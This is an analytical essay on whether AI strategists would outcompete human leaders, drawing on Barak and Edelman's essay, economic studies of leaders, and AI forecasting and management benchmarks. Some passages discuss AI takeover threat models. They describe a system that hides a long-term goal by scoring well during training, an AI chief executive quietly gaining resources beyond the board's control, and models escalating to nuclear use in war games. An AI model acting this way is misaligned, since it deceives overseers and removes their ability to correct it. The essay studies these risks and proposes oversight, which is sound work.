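Understanding is harder to score than a proof, and the Fields medallists' objection applies to any planner whose success people measure by solved problems. An AI system that excels at choosing strategies for famous conjectures may have no reason to look for an obscure question whose answer would explain several of them at once. Mathematicians who want such a result would have to choose the question themselves or find a way to reward an AI system for choosing it. As AI solves more of the famous problems, fewer ready-made goals will remain, and choosing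 the next question will take more judgement than choosing to work on the Riemann hypothesis did.

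## Company and state strategy: how much a better planner could gain

Company and state strategy looks strongly planning-bound, because companies fail when they choose the wrong market and countries stay poor under bad policies. The planning gap could still be small if nobody can see far enough ahead to choose much better than people already do. The head of a company or a government may also wait ten years for a strategy's results and still not know whether another strategy would have done better.

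### Why a better strategist might gain little

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made this case in their 2022 essay, in reply to the fear that AI systems with goals of their own would outcompete people and take over. Barak and Edelman accept that people may one day build AI systems that far outperform them in many fields, including systems that plan over years. They think people could still keep up, for these reasons:

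1. People can judge some work on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. They can't judge a company's strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out.
2. The further ahead a planner looks, the less predictable events become, so extra analytic skill earns less.
3. AI systems will therefore have their greatest advantage in short tasks, and an AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI chief executive.
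4. People can use AI systems for the short tasks too. An AI system that plans for the long term then has to beat people with AI engineers and advisers, and its only extra advantage is in the work where skill earns least.

Barak and Edelman illustrate the last step by comparing two ways of running a company. In the first, an AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and explains its suggestions in measurable terms. It might propose selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human chief executive would decide. In the second, an AI chief executive chooses a long-term strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company sticks to it, much as a chess program might give up its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply. The board would have to follow the strategy blindly, and Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would.

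Barak and Edelman also doubt that such strategies exist outside games. If they are wrong, strategy would become like chess. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program could beat programs playing alone, but Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since programs became much stronger, presumably because the person no longer adds anything.

A reader objected to the essay's division of work, pointing out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Good software engineers also plan years ahead, while many companies think mostly about the next quarter. The correction is fair, but it barely weakens the argument if the planning horizon depends on the subgoal rather than the profession.

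### How far ahead skill still pays

Improving forecast accuracy has diminishing returns in a chaotic system, where small errors grow quickly. Suppose a company's forecast of its market becomes useless when the error reaches 100%, and the error doubles every year. A planner who starts with an error of 12.5% can see three years ahead. Cutting that initial error to an eighth would let the planner see six years ahead, and cutting it to a thousandth would extend the forecast to about thirteen years.

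But three extra years could matter a great deal to a company. Take the earlier firm that chooses one of 100 plans, and suppose a human planner's forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 with results one year ahead, while an AI planner's have 0.9. Each further year multiplies the human figure by 0.8 and the AI figure by 0.9. The plans they choose will then have these average values, in standard deviations:

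| Years until the result | Human planner | AI planner | Planning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.26 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.48 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

As Barak and Edelman expect, the AI planner's forecasting advantage over a human eventually shrinks as the horizon lengthens, but it grows first. Both planners forecast well one year ahead and poorly 25 years ahead. In between, the AI can still predict something when the human is almost guessing. Barak and Edelman allow for this middle range when they quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises people to work on questions that are neither too easy nor hopeless. They assume that company and state strategy mostly falls on the hopeless side, but give little evidence for that beyond weather forecasts and a remark about macroeconomics.

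Distant plans may also differ more in value. If plans for 25 years ahead vary four times as much in value as plans for 5 years ahead, the gap in the last row is worth about as much as the gap in the second row. But if the AI planner shares its forecasts with the human and she believes them, the gap closes at every horizon.

In a discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, a defender of its argument adds that complicated rules are more sensitive to noise than simple ones, so the simple part of a strategy accounts for most of its success in the long run. This is a good reason to expect little from a plan with hundreds of dependent steps, but a weaker reason to expect little from a better planner, who might know this and choose a better simple plan.

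### What the Swedish scores measure

Barak and Edelman support their view with data on Swedish men from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, which uses scores from the army's entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
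| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors scored higher on reasoning tests than the heads of large companies, who earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick reasoning were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores. They think companies would already be hiring cleverer chief executives if doing so were profitable.

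The table also contains evidence against them, since the average score rises with company size. Doctors may score highly because medical schools select students by their marks, whether or not the daily work requires such high scores.

Leaders would also have modest scores if the job needed many different abilities. Suppose it needs ten unrelated and equally important traits. Someone three standard deviations above average on their total will be only about 0.95 standard deviations above average on each trait, close to the figure for heads of large companies. An AI system that was average on nine of the traits but ten standard deviations above average on reasoning would have a slightly higher total. Real traits don't add up this simply, and a leader nobody trusts may fail however well she reasons. But we can't conclude from leaders' modest scores that a much larger advantage would be worth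 little.

Army tests probably also miss much of what makes a good leader. *Novel way to measure leadership skills via causal inference (and AI)?* (Stehlík, 2025) describes how experiments by Weidmann and colleagues controlled for managers' fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, to isolate what they contributed as managers. Edelman later agreed, in a reply to a critic of Barak and Edelman's article, that its point about chief executives might be its weakest.

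### Is one good long plan enough?

Another reader pointed out that an AI system needs to find only one elaborate plan that gives it a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such plan. This is logically correct. If there are 1,000 places to look and each independently has a 0.1% chance of containing such a plan, the chance that at least one exists is 63%.

The AI system also has to recognise the plan that would work. Suppose there is exactly one among 1,000, and the system's forecasts always approve of it but also approve of 1% of the bad ones. The system will then have about 11 promising plans and no way to tell which would work without trying them. It will soon find out if each takes a week to try, but if each takes five years and costs a fortune, it will probably run out of money first. One exploitable plan is therefore a serious threat where failed attempts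 use little time and money or are hard to notice, and a smaller threat where each attempt commits a whole company.

Barak and Edelman's conclusion is also narrower than the reader's objection implies. They think the feared takeover requires AI systems with long-term goals to dominate all others in several key fields, even after people have short-horizon AI to help them. A rival with one brilliant plan might win a market without meeting that condition.

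### Reinforcement learning since 2022

The essay's technical claims have aged unevenly. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and explained why long tasks are hard for it. If a system gets a score only at the end, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a useful score is

(1 − d)ᴴ

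where d is the chance of a dead end at each step and H is the number of steps. With a 1% chance, a system gets through 100 steps 37% of the time and through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

The formula still holds, but d has fallen. When d is 0.1%, a system completes 1,000 steps 37% of the time. Modern AI systems learn from enormous amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, so they rarely start by guessing blindly, and the resulting agents do long tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 453*, describes MirrorCode, a test by METR and Epoch AI in which models must recreate complex existing programs on their own. He concludes that the models are more capable at some kinds of coding than most people think.

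These successes don't refute the whole argument, because a program is short-term work in Barak and Edelman's sense. People can test it as soon as it is finished. A system can be trained on thousands of attempts at a ten-year company strategy only in a simulation, and a simulated market may reward strategies that would fail in a real one. In *State of AI safety*, Barak (2026) wrote that capabilities were still improving exponentially. Barak and Edelman's essay had also predicted rapid progress, but mainly in tasks that people can grade.

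Barak and Edelman also claimed that systems trained on short-term goals are unlikely to develop long-term ones. Their example was GPT-3, an early language model that learned to predict the next word of human writing. Once a text has repeated "blah" ten times, the next word is easy to predict, so a model whose goal was to maximise its total score over a long text might write "blah" forever. GPT-3 didn't, because its training scored each prediction separately.

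A critic of Barak and Edelman described a way this could fail. If a system acquired a long-term goal during training, it would have a reason to score well on every short task, since a low score would lead the training to change that goal. It would then look just like a system whose only goal is the present task. Barak and Edelman had acknowledged in a footnote that short-term training could accidentally produce long-term goals, but they expected preventing this to be easier than giving a long-term system the right goals.

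They had also hoped that people could extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system. Edelman later agreed that this would probably be extremely hard. That difficulty is another reason to train AI for short horizons from the start.

### Leaders who died in office

The Swedish scores can't show how much it matters who plans. Economists have looked for more direct evidence in what happens when a leader changes. This is difficult because a government can cause a recession but can also lose power because of one.

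Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths is more or less random. They found 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000. For each, they compared the country's economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more around these deaths than it usually does.

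They were larger. The variance of the changes was 1.312 times what it would normally be. Jones and Olken turn this ratio, J, into the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average:

θ = √((J − 1)σ² / (T(1 − ρ)))

Here σ is the typical yearly variation in growth (6 percentage points), T is the number of years on each side (five), and ρ is how similar one leader is to the next. If successive leaders are unrelated, θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. An economy that grew by 3.5% a year instead of 2% would be about 16% larger after ten years.

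Almost all of this effect came from autocracies, where a standard deviation made a difference of 2.1 points, and especially from those without political parties or a legislature. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies. The best-known case is China, which grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death. Forced collective farming and the Cultural Revolution were bad plans that careful execution would not have fixed.

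A leader's effect includes more than the quality of their strategy. An autocrat may steal, start a war or not want growth, and a better planner with the same aims might do even more damage. The results also compare human leaders only with each other, so they show that countries can gain or lose a lot depending on who is in charge, but not that an available planner could beat the best leaders.

Choosing a better leader in advance is harder still. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated how much individual national leaders contributed to growth, and few of the estimates were statistically different from zero. Even years later, it is difficult to know which leaders were good for growth. A country might therefore have a lot to gain from a better planner but no reliable way to find one.

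### Separating leaders from luck

Deaths in office are rare, so Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, developed a test that uses every change of leader. Suppose a company's profits are 4, 4 and 9 in three successive years, with one chief executive for the first two years and another for the third. The average profit under each executive explains all the variation. If the second executive had instead served first, for one year, the averages would explain only 25% of it. If the real order fits better than most shuffled orders across many companies, the leaders probably made a difference.

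The shuffling matters because good and bad years come in runs. A leader who happens to serve during a boom looks excellent, and earlier studies of chief executives often counted this luck as skill. Berry and Fowler keep each leader's term together when they shuffle, so the runs affect the false leaders as much as the real ones.

The real order of national leaders explained 27.5% of the variation in growth, compared with an average of 24.4% for the shuffled orders. Only 3 of 1,000 shuffles explained more than the real order. Berry and Fowler estimate that differences between leaders account for about 24% of the variation within countries, and that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 points of growth, almost exactly Jones and Olken's figure. Like Jones and Olken, they found no sign of an effect in countries that were always democracies. However, they report that earlier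 work by Easterly and Pennings found leaders varying at least as much in those countries as elsewhere.

| Leaders | Effect on the main results |
|---|---|
| National leaders | About 24% of variation in growth |
| US governors | About 18% of variation in crime, but no clear effect on income or employment |
| US mayors | No clear effect on income, employment or crime |
| Chief executives | No clear effect on profits |
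| Coaches in professional and college sport | About 21–30% of variation in wins |

Berry and Fowler found a clear effect of chief executives on only one of nine financial measures, cash holdings, despite having data on nearly 600 large American companies from 1970 onwards. With nine separate tests, there is a 37% chance that at least one would show a clear effect by luck alone.

This fits Barak and Edelman's view that better strategists gain little, but there are two other explanations. First, boards may choose such similar people that replacing one with another hardly matters, as with the ten project leaders who had all learned the same method. Berry and Fowler mention this possibility. Second, their test links each year's results to whoever was in charge at the time. If a chief executive makes a ten-year investment and leaves after five years, the successor gets much of the credit, so the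 test is weakest for long-range strategy.

Coaches, who have a clear goal and learn the score within hours, had the most consistent effects, but not all of these came from strategy. In professional American football, coaches accounted for about 30% of the variation in fumbles and penalties, which probably reflects training and discipline. They hardly differed in how often their teams chose to pass rather than run, perhaps because they all follow the same rules of thumb. In baseball, managers had more effect on runs allowed, which depend partly on when they change pitchers, than on runs scored.

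Berry and Fowler also show how easily luck can look like talent. In 1945 Adam Walsh had the best first season of any coach in the history of the National Football League. In 62% of their simulations of a league where every coach was equally good, at least one coach had a first season as impressive as Walsh's. One excellent year would likewise be weak evidence of an AI strategist's skill.

### Business ideas and the people who run them

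Investors in young companies have long argued about whether to bet on the business idea (the "horse") or the management (the "jockey"). Many turned down Cisco, later a giant in computer networking, because its team seemed weak. Don Valentine of the investment firm Sequoia invested anyway because he saw a huge market.

In *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009) followed 50 venture-backed companies from an early business plan to going public and, where possible, to an annual report about three years later. Only one company changed its main line of business, though many broadened or narrowed what they offered. Managers changed much more. Of the chief executives at the time of the business plan, 72% were still in charge when the company went public and only 44% by the annual report.

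Kaplan and colleagues then examined the young non-financial companies that went public in 2004 and found that about 7.5% had changed their line of business. They conclude that investors should give a little more weight to the business, because a company can replace a poor manager more easily than a poor idea.

If that is right, the original choice of business is a subgoal that is hard to correct. Even if the people who chose it leave, their successors keep working towards it. The founders' judgement therefore matters a great deal at the start, and replacing the chief executive with a better planner five years later may achieve little.

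Every company in these samples went public, though, and companies with hopeless ideas mostly didn't get that far. The survivors' businesses were stable, but failing companies might still have saved themselves by changing direction. Kaplan and colleagues consider a case in which no company changes its business, while all the losers and only half of the winners replace their managers. Good early management would then matter too. They think this case is unlikely but can't rule it out without data on failed companies.

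Chicago Booth Review's *Should the 'Jockey' Come Before the 'Horse'?* (2025) describes research by Young Soo Jang and Steve Kaplan on a venture capital firm's internal decisions from 2015 to 2021. The research suggests that venture capital investors tend to put too much weight on founding teams. A planner could correct this by changing how it weighs facts the firm already has.

### Teaching founders to test a strategy

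*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reports four randomised trials that, unlike the research above, deliberately changed how people planned. The trials covered 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. The same instructors taught all the firms, for free, how to describe a business model and run interviews, surveys and experiments. Half of the firms also learned to use these tools as a scientist might. They wrote down a theory of why customers would want the product, derived predictions from it, tested them and changed their minds if the results were bad.

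One founder who sold consumer electronics believed that his customers knew little about technology and only wanted to solve a problem. He predicted that they would rather buy a solution for a particular device than a product with a list of specifications. He advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and they sold much better than his other memory cards. Memory cards became a third of his business.

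Over up to 16 months, the training had these effects compared with the ordinary course:

| Result | Effect of the training |
|---|---|
| Founder abandoned the project | 9.8 percentage points more likely |
| Founder made exactly one radical change of direction | 8.3 points more likely |
| Founder made more than two radical changes | 3.7 points less likely |
| Average total revenue | About €7,000 higher |

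A gain of €7,000 is large relative to the roughly €15,750 that the average firm in the study earned, but the estimate is uncertain. Many firms earned nothing while one earned almost €1.5 million, and only one of the four trials showed a statistically clear effect on revenue on its own. The effect on abandoning projects was more consistent, though it doesn't prove that founders abandoned the right ones, since nobody can know what those projects would have earned.

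Even so, these trials are unusually good evidence that some ordinary planners have a planning gap and can narrow it. Founders improved by finding out sooner that a plan was bad, which makes mistakes easier to correct and long-range foresight less necessary. An AI adviser could plausibly teach the same habits, and a human planner who already has them would lose less by staying in charge.

The trials covered small firms whose tests took weeks, but a government can't try a pension system on a few people and drop it a month later.

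### AI systems as forecasters and managers

Forecasting is the skill that long-range strategy most obviously needs, and several tests compare AI systems with people on it. In ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, both give probabilities for possible future events. The benchmark uses the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who always says 90% and is right nine times in ten scores 0.09.

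In October 2025, the best human forecasters had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). Models had already overtaken the general public, and the institute's trend line put them level with the best humans around the end of 2026. The benchmark began in 2024, so the results covered forecasts of little more than a year ahead at most. The disagreement about strategy depends on whether the models' skill fades faster or more slowly than people's as forecasts extend to ten years, which these results can't show.

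Running a business also requires a planner to keep to a sensible plan. In Vending-Bench, a test the company Andon Labs published in 2025, an AI system runs a simulated vending machine business for months. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But its worst run lost money, and models sometimes misread a delivery date and then became increasingly confused. One human attempt is a weak basis for comparison, and these models are now old. The test suggests that even then an AI system could earn more than an untrained person at simple commerce, though not reliably.

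War games are closer to state strategy, and the results are more alarming. According to the newsletter *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played simulated crises against one another and used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and no model surrendered. Human experts had been much less aggressive in similar simulations, but those were not the same game, and a model may treat a simulation as fiction. Still, a system could forecast and plan well while choosing risks that few human leaders would accept.

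Barak and Edelman's argument depends on a person working with a short-horizon AI adviser, but none of these tests includes such a team. Researchers could test people alone, AI systems alone, and people with these advisers in the same simulated market. If the advised people did nearly as well as the AI systems alone, an organisation would lose little by keeping human planners.

### What a company would risk for a better strategist

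A company with a slightly worse planner can be at risk even when events are unpredictable. A casino can't predict any spin of the wheel, but it profits from a small advantage over many spins. Suppose two firms compete for 101 contracts, and the firm with the AI planner has a 55% chance of winning each one. It has about an 84% chance of winning most of them. If the firms compete only once, over a single choice of market, its chance of winning is 55%.

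But frequent contests like these produce quick results, so the firm with the human chief executive can also give them to short-horizon AI. That leaves a long-term AI planner with the few large decisions whose results take years to arrive. An advantage of a few percentage points in those decisions is worth a lot if the stakes are high, but high stakes don't guarantee that better foresight is possible, and the board may never be able to tell whether it had an advantage.

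These decisions are also the most dangerous to hand over. Suppose an AI chief executive asks the board to accept three years of losses, buy a chain of small suppliers and move the company's records to new data centres, for reasons too complicated to explain. The plan might be the business equivalent of a brilliant queen sacrifice, or a way for the system to gain resources that nobody can later take back. The early steps look the same, and by the time the results arrive the board may have lost the power to change course. MONA would discourage the plan in either case.

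If Barak and Edelman are right, a company can refuse to use a long-term AI planner and stay competitive. If they are wrong, refusing becomes a competitive disadvantage just as the systems become capable enough to be most dangerous, and a company could lose its market because it was careful.

Competition can also push companies to adopt AI strategists whose expected harm exceeds their benefit, because a company keeps the gains while others share the risk. Suppose an AI strategist would raise a company's profits by $5 million a year, but with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, mostly to other people. The expected damage is $20 million a year, four times the gain. The company may still adopt it, particularly if it expects its rivals to do so. A law requiring all of them to keep human planners would remove much of this pressure, since a company loses less by keeping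 them when its competitors do too. Countries have no common lawmaker, so a government that fears a rival's AI strategist has more reason to adopt its own.

A board could get some of the gain without handing over control by using the method Camuffo and colleagues taught to founders. The AI system would propose a strategy and state what the company should see after six months if its reasoning is sound. The board would approve only that stage, and would stop if the prediction failed. This would work for a plan to win customers in a new country, where early sales help predict later ones. The method would rule out a strategy that appears to be failing for nine years before succeeding in the tenth, even if the AI system were right about it.
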